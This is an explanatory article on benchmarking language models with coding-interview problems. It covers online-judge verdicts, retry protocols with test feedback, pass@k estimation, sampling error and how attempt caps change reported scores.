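# Measuring Language Models on Coding-Interview Problems with Test Feedback and a Limited Number of Retries

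## How an online judge scores a program and how a model is given another try

A coding-interview problem is a short programming exercise with an exact specification. It describes an input, states what output a correct program must produce, and limits the size of the input and the time and memory the program may use. Software companies give these problems to job candidates, and researchers now give them to large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to measure how well the models program.

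Experimenters usually test the model's programs with an online judge, a platform such as LeetCode or Codeforces that runs a submitted program on stored tests and returns a verdict. The score is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test. When a program fails, some experimenters record the failure and move on, while others show the model the judge's error message and let it submit again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Extra attempts can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a score means little unless the reader knows whether the model could retry and how many times.

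### From the interview to the benchmark

*How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (Bell, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional technical interview, in which a candidate writes code for a problem about data structures and algorithms, typically on a whiteboard or in a plain text editor, and explains the reasoning aloud while an interviewer watches. Companies use the session to judge both technical skill and communication. Live coding is now one of several stages, and *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) also lists online assessments, take-home assignments and system-design interviews.

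Online assessments need automatic grading, which online judges already provided for programming contests. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) describes commercial platforms, such as Codility and HackerRank, that help recruiters test candidates this way, while LeetCode serves people preparing for interviews. According to *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?* (Billah and Codabux, 2024), recruiters also screen résumés by a candidate's record on such sites because sorting résumés by hand takes too long.

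Researchers also use online judges because they can mark thousands of programs by one standard with no human reader. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, chose LeetCode for its orderly collection of problems, its rich tests and its emphasis on time and memory. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiveCodeBench* that thousands of human contestants have already worked through contest problems, so badly worded or broken ones tend to be noticed.

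### One problem, from prompt to verdict

LeetCode's *Add Digits*, which the site labels "easy", is short enough to work through in full. The task is to take an integer and repeatedly add its digits until one digit remains. In the problem statement's two examples, 38 becomes 3 + 8 = 11 and then 1 + 1 = 2, while 0 stays 0. The input can be any integer from 0 to 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion. The examples are also sample tests, which anyone can see before writing code. The judge also runs hidden tests, which it does not show beforehand.

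LeetCode supplies starter code with a function for the solver to complete, while Codeforces requires a whole program, and the prompt has to reflect this difference. For *Add Digits*, Zhang and Kothari told the model to act as a software developer, named the programming language, and pasted in the statement, the input limits, the starter code and the sample tests. They asked for executable code and no explanation.

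Suppose the model returns this Python program:

```python
class Solution:
    def addDigits(self, num: int) -> int:
        for _ in range(2):
            num = sum(int(d) for d in str(num))
        return num
```

The program adds the digits exactly twice. Two rounds are enough for 38 and 0, so it passes both sample tests. But 199 needs three rounds, because its digits add up to 19, then 10, then 1. If 199 is among the hidden tests, the program outputs 10 instead of 1, and the submission fails. A loop that runs until the number drops below 10 would pass.

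The judge reaches its verdict in three steps, which Wasik and colleagues call submission, assessment and scoring. First it compiles the program if the language requires that. Then it runs the program on each test, which consists of an input, a reference output and resource limits, and records a status for that test. Finally it combines the statuses into an overall verdict. The verdict is "accepted" only if every test's status is "accepted", so a program that fails one test in a hundred scores the same as one that fails all of them. When a program fails, the verdict is usually the first status other than "accepted".

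Experimenters can submit programs to the platform itself, as Zhang and Kothari did, or build their own judge. LeetCode does not release its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, and added some failing tests collected from the site. This gave them an average of 19 tests per LeetCode problem, compared with the several hundred per problem that Zhang and Kothari report. Acceptance by a home-made judge is therefore not equivalent to acceptance by LeetCode, even for the same problem.

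### What each verdict reveals

LeetCode sorts submissions under six verdicts. *Add Digits* can produce all of them:

| Verdict | What happened | A program for *Add Digits* that could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Correct output on every test, within the limits | Adds digits until the number is below 10 |
| Compile error | The code failed a check before running | Lacks the colon after the function header |
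| Runtime error | The program crashed | Tries to step through an integer as if it were a list |
| Wrong answer | The program finished in time with incorrect output | Adds the digits exactly twice |
| Time limit exceeded | The program was still running when its time ran out | Computes each sum but never stores it, so the loop never ends |
| Memory limit exceeded | The program needed more memory than the limit allows | Builds a table of answers for all two billion inputs first |

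Python has no true compilation step, but *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024), a benchmark of models' ability to predict verdicts, follows Codeforces in using "compilation error" for syntax errors caught before the program runs. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) counts refusals, unfinished code and code in the wrong language as compile or runtime errors, so these verdicts can include cases where the model never offered a solution.

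When a submission fails, the experimenter can pass the judge's message on to the model, and some messages help much more than others. For compile and runtime errors, Zhang and Kothari forwarded the error text, which often comes close to diagnosing the problem. The third program in the table, for example, would produce a Python error stating that an integer "is not iterable", which is the mistake in the code.

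For a wrong answer, they forwarded the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. For the faulty program above, the input would be 199, the expected output 1 and the actual output 10. In their experiment, a message for a harder problem about equalizing the numbers in an array gave the array [55, 52, 29, 11] with costs of 18 and 2, an expected output of 118 and an actual output of 122. Such a message doesn't identify the faulty line, but it gives the model a concrete case to work through, and that test is no longer hidden.

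A model that retries on LeetCode gets more help than a contestant would on many other platforms. Wasik and colleagues note that online judges rarely explain why an answer is wrong. Kattis' *List of possible judgements*, the help page of another judge, calls the wrong-answer verdict the most frustrating because it typically comes with no extra information. A judge documented in edX course material returns the verdict and the number of the failing test.

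Timeouts are much less informative. Zhang and Kothari told the model that the program had exceeded the maximum runtime and instructed it to optimize the algorithm's time complexity, the rate at which running time grows with the size of the input. Their memory message had the same form, and neither message included a test case. The advice about time complexity would be misleading for the endless loop in the table, because the algorithm is fast enough once the missing assignment is in place. LeetCode's help page lists an infinite loop, a slow algorithm and an invalid returned data structure as possible causes of a timeout. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) read 1,000 timed-out Codeforces submissions for *A Systematic Study of Time Limit Exceeded Errors in Online Programming Assignments* and found that slow input and output was also among the causes.

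Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because a judge stops a program when its time is up and cannot tell an endless loop from code that needed another tenth of a second. A timeout can also hide a memory problem. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reran timed-out programs with a hundred times the original time limit, and between 5% and 14% of them ran out of memory. The table-building program above might well time out before it runs out of memory, and so receive "time limit exceeded". On some judges it might instead receive "runtime error". Kattis warns that a refused request for memory can crash a program before the judge detects that it went over the limit.

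The rest of the vagueness in the feedback is the experimenter's choice. A user who posted *Hi Leetcode, what's the logic of counting TLE?* on the site's forum could see that a program had timed out on test 112 of 113, and could rerun that test separately. Jain and colleagues pass the failing input to the model after a timeout. Two studies can therefore both report returning the judge's feedback when they gave their models quite different information.

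Judging usually stops at the first failure, so the judge's message describes only that failure. A program that gives a wrong answer on an early test may also crash or time out on a later one. A model can therefore fix the reported fault and then fail because of another that was in its program from the start.

### The retry procedure

The procedure itself is simple:

1. The experimenter sends the model the problem prompt.
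2. The model writes a complete program. This is attempt 1.
3. The experimenter submits the program, and the judge returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is "accepted", the problem counts as solved and the procedure stops.
5. If the program fails and attempts remain, the experimenter adds the judge's message to the conversation. The model writes a new program, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. If the last permitted attempt fails, the problem counts as failed.

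The attempt cap, K, is the largest number of attempts allowed. A repair round is an attempt made after the model has seen its failed program and the judge's message, so K attempts include at most K − 1 repair rounds. This matters when comparing studies, because some count attempts and others count corrections. Zhang and Kothari allowed ten attempts, and Billah and Codabux allowed five, partly because they were copying programs and messages by hand. *Which LLM should I use?* (2024) describes a maximum of three corrections, so K is 4. The self-repair test of Jain and colleagues allows one correction, so K is 2. Technical failures should not count as attempts. For example, LeetCode's "Timeout" notice, unlike "time limit exceeded", only means that the server was busy.

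The experimenter also has to decide how much of the earlier conversation to include in each prompt. Zhang and Kothari kept all of it, so the prompt for a fifth attempt contained four failed programs and four feedback messages. An alternative is to include only the latest failure, which keeps the prompt short, but the model may then repeat a mistake from two attempts earlier.

Another choice is the sampling temperature. A language model writes a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a score z to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, the split is about 61 to 39 at T = 0.9. At T = 0.1 it is roughly 98 to 2, and the model will write nearly the same program every time.

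Zhang and Kothari set the temperature to 0.1 for single attempts and 0.9 for retries on the three of their four models that accepted the setting. They also changed top-p, which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a given total. They used 0.95 for single attempts and 0.3 for retries. With top-p at 0.3, the more likely token in the example wins every draw because its probability alone exceeds 30%, so the high temperature adds less variety than it appears to. The first program in a retry run also comes from different settings than the program in a single-attempt run, so a comparison between the two runs reflects the settings as well as the feedback.

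Finally, the experimenter decides whether the model can run code before submitting. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) asks models to find an input that breaks a given program, and its prompts allow up to ten code runs before the final submission. Under a similar rule for *Add Digits*, a model could run its program on 199, notice the wrong answer, 10, and correct the loop before submitting. This would count as one attempt, even though the model had already debugged its program.

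### Three protocols

When a model gets one attempt per problem and no feedback, its score is the single-attempt pass rate, written pass@1. A model that submits the faulty program above fails *Add Digits*, however small the error.

Under the second protocol, the model makes several independent attempts, and the experimenter sends the original prompt each time without the failed program or any message. This is known as blind resampling. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. The sampling must be random, since a model that always wrote the same program would gain nothing from more tries. On *Add Digits*, the model may again set the number of rounds to two on its second attempt.

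The third protocol is the retry procedure, which gives the model feedback after each failure. It measures success within K attempts, the share of problems solved by attempt K, which Zhang and Kothari call the iterative success rate, or ISR@K. For the second attempt at *Add Digits*, the model receives its failed program and the information that the program returned 10 for 199 instead of 1.

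## The single-attempt pass rate and its sampling error

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve *Add Digits* in one run and fail it in the next. Each problem has some probability p that a single attempt passes, and pass@1 is the average of p over all the problems. One run through the problems only estimates that average.

Several attempts per problem give a better estimate of p. If c of n attempts pass, the estimate is c/n, and researchers still call the average over problems pass@1, because the "1" refers to the number of attempts the model is allowed, not the number of times it was run. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, reports its scores as pass@1 although the models in its main comparison answered each question three times.

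### Estimating pass@k

If each attempt at a problem passes independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this probability over the problems. The usual method of estimating it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex.

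The obvious method is to generate k programs per problem and count the problem as solved if any of them passes. This is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated for each problem

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct program.

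Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem, three of them pass, and the experimenter wants pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

A shortcut is to substitute c/n = 0.3 for p, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. This is equivalent to drawing five times from the ten programs with replacement, so the same failed program can be drawn more than once.

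The shortcut's estimates are too low on average, although 0.832 is the correct answer if p is 0.3. The experimenter doesn't know p and has to rely on c, which changes from one batch of ten programs to the next. For a problem with p = 0.3, the shortcut averages 0.760 over all possible batches, while the formula of Chen and colleagues averages exactly 0.832. The shortcut is biased because an unlucky batch lowers its estimate by more than an equally lucky batch raises it. The other formula has no such bias, because the programs in any given group of k all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of groups that fail completely also averages (1 − p)^k.

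The bias also makes studies hard to compare because it shrinks as n grows. A model can appear to improve merely because the experimenter drew more samples. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

A similar mistake is to calculate pass@k from a published overall pass@1 instead of from the counts for each problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of hand-written Python exercises, with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100 samples each. If every problem had had a 28.8% chance of being solved per attempt, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but the problems varied widely in difficulty. For three problems printed in the Codex paper, the chance that a single program passed was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With five attempts, these chances rise to nearly 1, 0.61 and 0.02, an average of 0.54. Putting the average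 single-attempt chance of 0.36 into the formula gives 0.89 instead.

The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where variety among the programs helps. A paper's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different temperatures.

### How far off a score can be

If a model gets one attempt at each of N problems drawn at random from a large pool and solves a fraction s of them, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/N). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a score of 89.1% on 450 problems, a result discussed in the next section, the standard error is 1.47 percentage points and the interval is about ±2.9 points, or 86.2% to 92.0%. On 100 problems, the interval would be ±6.1 points for the same score and ±9.8 points for a score of 50%. Halving the width of the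 interval requires four times as many problems.

This interval combines two kinds of error. One comes from the choice of problems, since another 450 might have been easier or harder for the model. The other is run-to-run variation, because the model might do better or worse on the same 450 if it tried them again. If V is the variance of p across problems and W is the average of p(1 − p), then V + W equals the s(1 − s) in the formula, with s standing for the true rate. With m attempts per problem, the variance of the score is

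V/N + W/(mN)

so extra attempts reduce only the second term.

A single-attempt pass rate can vary because the model's answers change between runs or because the problems are a sample. Suppose two models both score 50% on 100 problems. The first has an even chance of solving each problem, so another run on the same problems could easily give it 45% or 55%, but averaging many runs would make its score very precise. The second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% on every run, but a new set of 100 problems could just as easily give it 45% or 55%.

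Real results can be close to the second case. *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, five independent attempts at each of 40 medium LeetCode problems from 2022. The model failed all five attempts on 30 of the problems, and its 36 successes in 200 attempts all came from the other ten. More attempts at the same 40 problems would have changed the score much less than a different set of 40 could have.

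Experimenters can reduce run-to-run variation by lowering the temperature, but many current models don't allow it. Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *PerfArena* and could set the temperature to 0 for only two. The judge also adds some variation. When Rua and colleagues submitted the same programs to LeetCode five times each, a program's longest reported running time was typically 1.26 times its shortest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. So a program close to the time limit could pass on one submission and time out on the next.

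When two models attempt the same problems, much of the error from the choice of problems cancels out, because a hard set lowers both scores. The remaining error depends on how often exactly one of the two succeeds. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, a separate study from their retry experiment, Zhang and Kothari (2025) gave six models one attempt at each of 944 LeetCode problems. In Python, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.30% and GPT-4.1 solved 86.55%, a difference of 26 problems. These totals don't show how many problems only one of the two models solved. If there were 100 such problems, 63 solved by DeepSeek-R1 and 37 by GPT-4.1, the interval on the 2.75-point gap would be ±2.1 points and DeepSeek-R1 would be clearly ahead. If there were 200, split 113 to 87, the interval would be ±2.9 points and the gap could be chance.

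All these intervals assume that the problems are a random sample of the kind of problem the reader cares about. Experimenters often pick problems by hand, by topic or by date, and no formula based on N corrects for that.

### The mix of easy, medium and hard problems

LeetCode labels its problems easy, medium or hard, and an overall score depends on how many of each the experimenter includes. For example, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. GPT-3.5 solved 12 easy problems, 8 medium ones and no hard ones.

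Pooling GPT-4's results gives 55 of 166, or 33%. Averaging its rates of 76%, 26% and 7% with equal weight gives 36%. Both are fair summaries.

Other collections have different mixes. Arefin (2026), in *Beyond Pass Rate*, gathered 2,707 free LeetCode problems, of which 715 are easy, 1,368 medium and 624 hard. The 944 problems that Zhang and Kothari picked by hand include only 158 easy ones, along with 555 medium and 231 hard. The table applies GPT-4's three rates from 2023 to each mix:

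| Mix of problems | Easy | Medium | Hard | GPT-4's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 166 problems | 25% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 36% |
| Arefin's 2,707 problems | 26% | 51% | 23% | 35% |
| Zhang and Kothari's 944 problems | 17% | 59% | 24% | 30% |

The scores differ by as much as six points even though the model's pass rate at each level stays the same. A larger sample wouldn't remove this difference, because it comes from the weights given to the levels.

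Reporting the three levels separately avoids this issue, but each level has fewer problems than the full set, so its interval is wider. For GPT-4's 3 out of 45 on hard problems, the formula above gives 6.7% ± 7.3 points, which puts the lower limit below zero. Wilson's interval, a variant that works better for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%, runs from about 2% to 18%.

### Two sets of scores for GPT-3.5

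A much larger disagreement about GPT-3.5 appears within each difficulty level, so the difficulty mix cannot explain it. *Evaluating ChatGPT-3.5 Efficiency in Solving Coding Problems of Different Complexity Levels* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2024) tested the model on 1,475 LeetCode problems and reported that it solved 92% of the easy ones, 79% of the medium ones and 51% of the hard ones. *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (Hou and Ji, 2024) reported 58%, 18% and 1% for the same model.

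Hou and Ji took those lower figures from Tian and colleagues, who had in fact tested GPT-3.5 on two sets of 120 problems. One set dated from 2016–2020 and the other from 2022. They skipped 2021 because the model's training cutoff fell in September of that year. The figures that Hou and Ji quote are for the 2022 set only, and the older set gave very different results:

| | Li and Krishnamachari | Tian and colleagues, older set | Tian and colleagues, newer set | Hou and Ji, own test |
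|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,475, numbered up to 1825 | 120 from 2016–2020 | 120 from 2022 | 84 from after September 2021 |
| Model version | GPT-3.5-turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 |
| Main language | Python | Python | Python | Python |
| Score based on | One program per problem | Average of five attempts | Average of five attempts | First attempt |
| Easy | 92% | 95% | 58% | 67% |
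| Medium | 79% | 80% | 18% | 11% |
| Hard | 51% | 43% | 1% | 0% |

The two studies nearly agree on older problems. They differ most on hard problems, 51% against 43%, but Tian and colleagues' older set has only 40 hard problems, so the interval on their figure could be as wide as ±15 points. Li and Krishnamachari give no dates for their problems, but their set stops at number 1825, and LeetCode numbers problems roughly in the order it adds them, so the set leaves out the newest ones.

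Tian and colleagues used the same model version, language and prompt for old and new problems, and drew the same number of problems from the same four topics at each level. Differences in these therefore can't explain why the pass rate on medium problems fell from 80% on the old set to 18% on the new one, and the fall is far too large to be sampling error.

The prompts and settings differed between studies. Li and Krishnamachari asked for the program inside a JSON object, a structured text format, and set the temperature to 0.7. Tian and colleagues added a one-line request for Python to the end of the problem statement and kept the default settings. Either difference might change the score by a few points. So might the model version, which Li and Krishnamachari specify less exactly than Tian and colleagues do. But the two studies got similar scores on older problems with their different prompts,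 and Hou and Ji, who used another wording, got low scores on newer problems.

That leaves the age of the problems, which could matter for two reasons. GPT-3.5 may have seen the older problems and their solutions in training, which a later section examines. Or the newer problems may be harder, since a problem labeled "medium" in 2022 may be more difficult than one labeled "medium" in 2017. Tian and colleagues changed both at once when they moved from the older set to the newer one, and Li and Krishnamachari did not compare problems by date, so the two reasons can't be separated using either paper's results.

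GPT-3.5's score on medium LeetCode problems differed by about 60 points depending on how old the problems were, so anyone quoting a LeetCode score for the model needs to state their age.

### Single-attempt scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the best models scored far higher than GPT-4 had in its 2023 report. Zhang and Kothari tested models on 944 LeetCode problems covering greedy algorithms, sorting, binary search and trees. For each problem, they submitted one program per model and language, generated at a temperature of 0.1. In Python the scores ranged from 54.77% for Llama 3.3 to 89.30% for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. At its 2023 pass rates, GPT-4 would score about 30% on the same mix of difficulties, nearly 60 points below DeepSeek-R1, though the comparison is rough because the problems are different.

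Small models still score much lower. Arefin tested nine open models with up to 27 billion parameters in 12 programming languages. The best reached a mean correctness of 23.64%. This measure gives partial credit for passing some of the tests, so the model fully solved at most that share of the problems. Compile errors made up 63% of the failures across all nine models, so the low scores reflect trouble with syntax as well as with the problems themselves.

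Rua and colleagues finished testing a much stronger group of 13 models in November 2026. Each model had one attempt at each of 99 LeetCode problems, 33 per difficulty level, in each of seven programming languages, and LeetCode's own judge graded the solutions. Twelve of the models passed more than 90% of their attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 100% on easy and medium problems and 99% on hard ones, whereas GPT-4 had solved 3 of 45 hard problems.

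These 99 problems are not a random sample of LeetCode. Rua and colleagues wanted to compare how fast the models' programs run, so they chose problems on which slow accepted submissions take many times as long as fast ones. The problems were also public before the test, so the models may already have seen them.

The effective sample is also smaller than the 693 attempts each model made, because a model that finds the right algorithm for a problem in Python will probably find it in Java too. Rua and colleagues allow for this in their statistical tests of speed by resampling whole problems rather than single attempts, and the same caution applies to the pass rates. The simple formula fails at a pass rate of 100%, where it gives an interval of zero width. A model that solves all of 33 randomly chosen problems could still have a true pass rate as low as about 91%, at 95% confidence. With so few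 problems at each level, a model that solves every one may be no better than a model that misses one or two.

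## What a cap on attempts does to the measured score

The score from a single run can more than double depending on how many attempts the experimenter counts. In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, up to ten attempts at each of the 225 exercises in Aider Polyglot, a public benchmark covering six programming languages. After every failure, the model received the output of the failing tests. It solved 90 exercises (40%) on the first attempt, 173 (77%) within two attempts and 205 (91%) within ten.

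### Measuring a run with retries

Let S_K stand for success within K attempts, and h_j for the success rate at attempt j among the problems still unsolved at that point. The first attempt leaves a fraction 1 − h₁ of the problems unsolved, the second leaves a fraction 1 − h₂ of those, and so on. Multiplying the fractions gives the share that the model never solves, so

S_K = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − h_K) = 1 − ∏(1 − h_j)

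where the product runs over attempts 1 to K. For the run by Hudes, the numbers are:

| Attempt j | Unsolved before it | Solved on it | h_j | S_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 90 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 135 | 83 | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 52 | 23 | 44.2% | 87.1% |
| 4 | 29 | 2 | 6.9% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 27 | 4 | 14.8% | 89.8% |
| 6 | 23 | 2 | 8.7% | 90.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 0 | 0% | 90.7% |
| 8 | 21 | 1 | 4.8% | 91.1% |
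| 9 and 10 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 91.1% |

For K = 2, for example, the formula gives 1 − 0.600 × 0.385 = 0.769.

Within one run, S_K cannot fall as K grows, because the procedure stops at the first accepted program and further attempts can only add solved problems. Across separate runs, one with a higher cap can score lower by chance. Hudes set up the first two attempts identically in every run, and the score within two attempts still ranged from 71.1% to 79.6%.

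A score at K = 10 is therefore not comparable with a score at K = 2, and Hudes warns readers not to compare the 91.1% with the two-attempt scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard. A run with ten attempts also contains the scores for every smaller cap, so if experimenters publish the number of problems solved at each attempt, readers can compare two studies at the lower of their caps without new runs. Few experimenters explain their choice of cap. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, observe that developers of repair tools usually pick a small number without testing it. The researchers ran several such tools with up to ten repair rounds and found that the first three or four rounds brought most of the gain.

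The cap can change which model ranks first. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at 257 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked sixth on the first attempt, with 63.8%, and first within five attempts, with 93.8%. It already led narrowly after one repair round. Qwen3 32B fell from second place to fifth.

The gain in percentage points, S_K − S₁, is a poor guide to how well a model repairs its failures, because a model that starts low has more failures to repair. The rescue rate corrects for this. It is the share of first-attempt failures that the model solves later:

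R_K = (S_K − S₁) / (1 − S₁)

In the table above, the model rescued 115 of 135 failures, or 85%. On HumanEval, Arimbur found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17.1 points within five attempts and Flash gained 9.8. But Flash rescued a larger share of its failures, 16 of 22 (73%) compared with Pro's 28 of 44 (64%). Some of Pro's failures had little to do with programming, because its reasoning text occasionally kept the experimenter's software from extracting the code. A second attempt can fix that problem too, and the rescue rate includes such fixes.

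Neither measure shows how many attempts the model needs to solve a problem. Zhang and Kothari therefore add the median number of attempts, counting every unsolved problem as K + 1, where K is the cap. Two models may both solve 70% of their problems within ten attempts, one typically on the third and the other on the eighth, and the median distinguishes them. If a model solves fewer than half of the problems, however, the median is K + 1 no matter how many attempts the solved problems took.

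### Why the score levels off

The success rate usually falls from one attempt to the next, even when the model gets no feedback to learn from. A fall therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is running out of ideas or no longer learning from its errors.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and receives no feedback, so that its chance of solving a given problem is the same on every attempt. On 60 of the problems the chance is 0.9, on 25 it is 0.3 and on the other 15 it is zero. On average the results will be:

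| Attempt j | Unsolved before it | Solved on it | h_j | S_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 61.5 | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 38.5 | 10.7 | 27.7% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 27.9 | 4.2 | 15.1% | 76.4% |
| 4 | 23.6 | 2.6 | 11.1% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 21.0 | 1.8 | 8.6% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 16.0 | 0.3 | 1.9% | 84.3% |

The model's success rate drops from 61.5% on the first attempt to 27.7% on the second because the remaining problems are harder on average, although its chance of solving any given problem hasn't changed. Of the 38.5 problems left after the first attempt, 6 have a 0.9 chance of being solved, 17.5 have a 0.3 chance, and 15 are impossible. The average chance is therefore (6 × 0.9 + 17.5 × 0.3) / 38.5, or 27.7%.

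As with pass@k, a forecast based only on the average chance of success is far too high. If every problem had a 0.615 chance of being solved on each attempt, the score at K = 5 would be 1 − 0.385⁵ = 99.2% rather than 80.8%.

The score in this example cannot pass 85%, because 15 problems are impossible. A score can level off in much the same way even when no problem is impossible. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If attempts are independent, the success rate at attempt j is α / (α + β + j − 1). When both parameters are ½, the rates for the first four attempts are 50%, 25%, 16.7% and 12.5%, and the score is 75% at K = 5, 82% at K = 10 and 91% at K = 40. It keeps rising slowly towards 100% as K increases.

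For large K, the unsolved share in this model shrinks in proportion to K^(−α). Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is four times as many when α is ½. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this slow improvement to differences in the chance of success across problems. The probability that a given problem stays unsolved falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average over problems falls much more slowly because a few have a tiny chance of success. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result for any distribution of success probabilities that follows a power law near zero. A score that has barely moved since the seventh attempt may therefore be near its maximum, or it may still rise substantially with more attempts.

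In the example above, the success rate is 55% lower at the second attempt than at the first, and 75% lower at the third, even though the model does no debugging. The fall is steeper still if one counts newly solved problems as a share of all 100. This undercuts a well-known reading of retry data. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models up to six attempts at HumanEval problems, fitted an exponential curve to the results of successive attempts, and concluded that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

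Adnan and Kuhn have better evidence of a problem with long repair sessions. For nine of the models, they cleared the conversation partway through and had the model start again from the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. They tried two restart points per model, and the score rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.6% to 82.3%. If the attempts had been independent, clearing the conversation would have made no difference on average, so the failed programs in the prompt were probably lowering the scores of some of these models.

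### Signs that feedback changes the curve

If attempts are independent and each problem has a fixed chance of being solved, h_j cannot rise on average, because the problems left unsolved after each attempt tend to be harder. In the run by Hudes, it rose from 40.0% to 61.5% at the second attempt. It also rose in two runs that began with the same four attempts, from 37.8% to 60.0% and from 36.9% to 54.9%. Repeating the first attempt could not produce this pattern, particularly at the temperature of 0 that Hudes used, where a repeated prompt returns nearly the same program.

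This is probably because the first error message supplies information missing from the prompt. Kiecker and colleagues tested two versions of a tool called OpenCodeInterpreter, one with the tests in the first prompt and one without. With the tests in the prompt, the first repair round raised the share of completed tasks by 4.6% on average. Without them, the share rose almost tenfold. A large gain at the second attempt may therefore come from the added information about the task rather than from debugging.

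In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), which tests models on repairing software, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-max improved more in the third iteration than in the second. This is harder to explain by independent attempts, which would on average bring a smaller gain each time. The logs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that it plateaued because it typically edited the files in the first iteration and afterwards only rechecked them, so the later error logs led to no corrections. The edits, unlike the score alone, give direct evidence that the model wasn't using its feedback.

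After a model's score plateaus under one setting, the model may still be able to solve more of the remaining problems under another. Hudes switched Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to its slower reasoning mode after four ordinary attempts. In one run, two attempts in this mode solved 20 of the 28 exercises still open, and in a repeat they solved 14 of 25. In the run without the switch, six more ordinary attempts solved 7 of 27.

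### ChatGPT's repairs on LeetCode

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, tested GPT-3.5 on 728 LeetCode problems in C, C++, Java, Python and JavaScript. They submitted one program per problem and language, then asked the model to fix failed programs. Each repair conversation began with the problem, the failed program and LeetCode's error message. The model had up to five repair rounds, so K = 6 counting the original program.

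For wrong answers, they drew 50 problems at random, which gave 157 failed programs across the five languages. The model repaired 25 of these (16%). It did far better on easy problems (16 of 35) than on medium (7 of 89) or hard ones (2 of 33). Most of the repairs (21 of 25) took a single round.

Success rates fell from 13% in the first repair round to almost nothing afterward. Two graduate students classified the defects and found that 62 of the 157 failed programs used an algorithm unsuited to the problem. The model repaired one of those 62, compared with 24 of the other 95. Programs that needed a complete rewrite therefore made up a larger share of the remaining programs after the first round, so a sharp drop was to be expected even if the model could use more than one error message.

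The cap also kept some repairs out of the score. Liu and colleagues picked ten of the unrepaired programs at random and raised the limit to ten rounds. The model fixed two of them, one in the tenth round. Ten programs are too few for a reliable rate, but if the model could fix a fifth of all 132 unrepaired programs this way, the longer limit would double the number of repairs.

For the other verdicts, Liu and colleagues recorded whether the original fault disappeared and whether LeetCode accepted the program. The middle column below counts programs that ended as accepted or with a less basic fault, such as one that used to crash but then ran to the end and gave a wrong answer.

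| Original verdict | Failed programs | Original fault gone | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile error | 156 | 115 (74%) | 40 (26%) |
| Runtime error | 184 | 143 (78%) | 52 (28%) |
| Time limit exceeded | 140 | 108 (77%) | 44 (31%) |
| Wrong answer | 157 | – | 25 (16%) |

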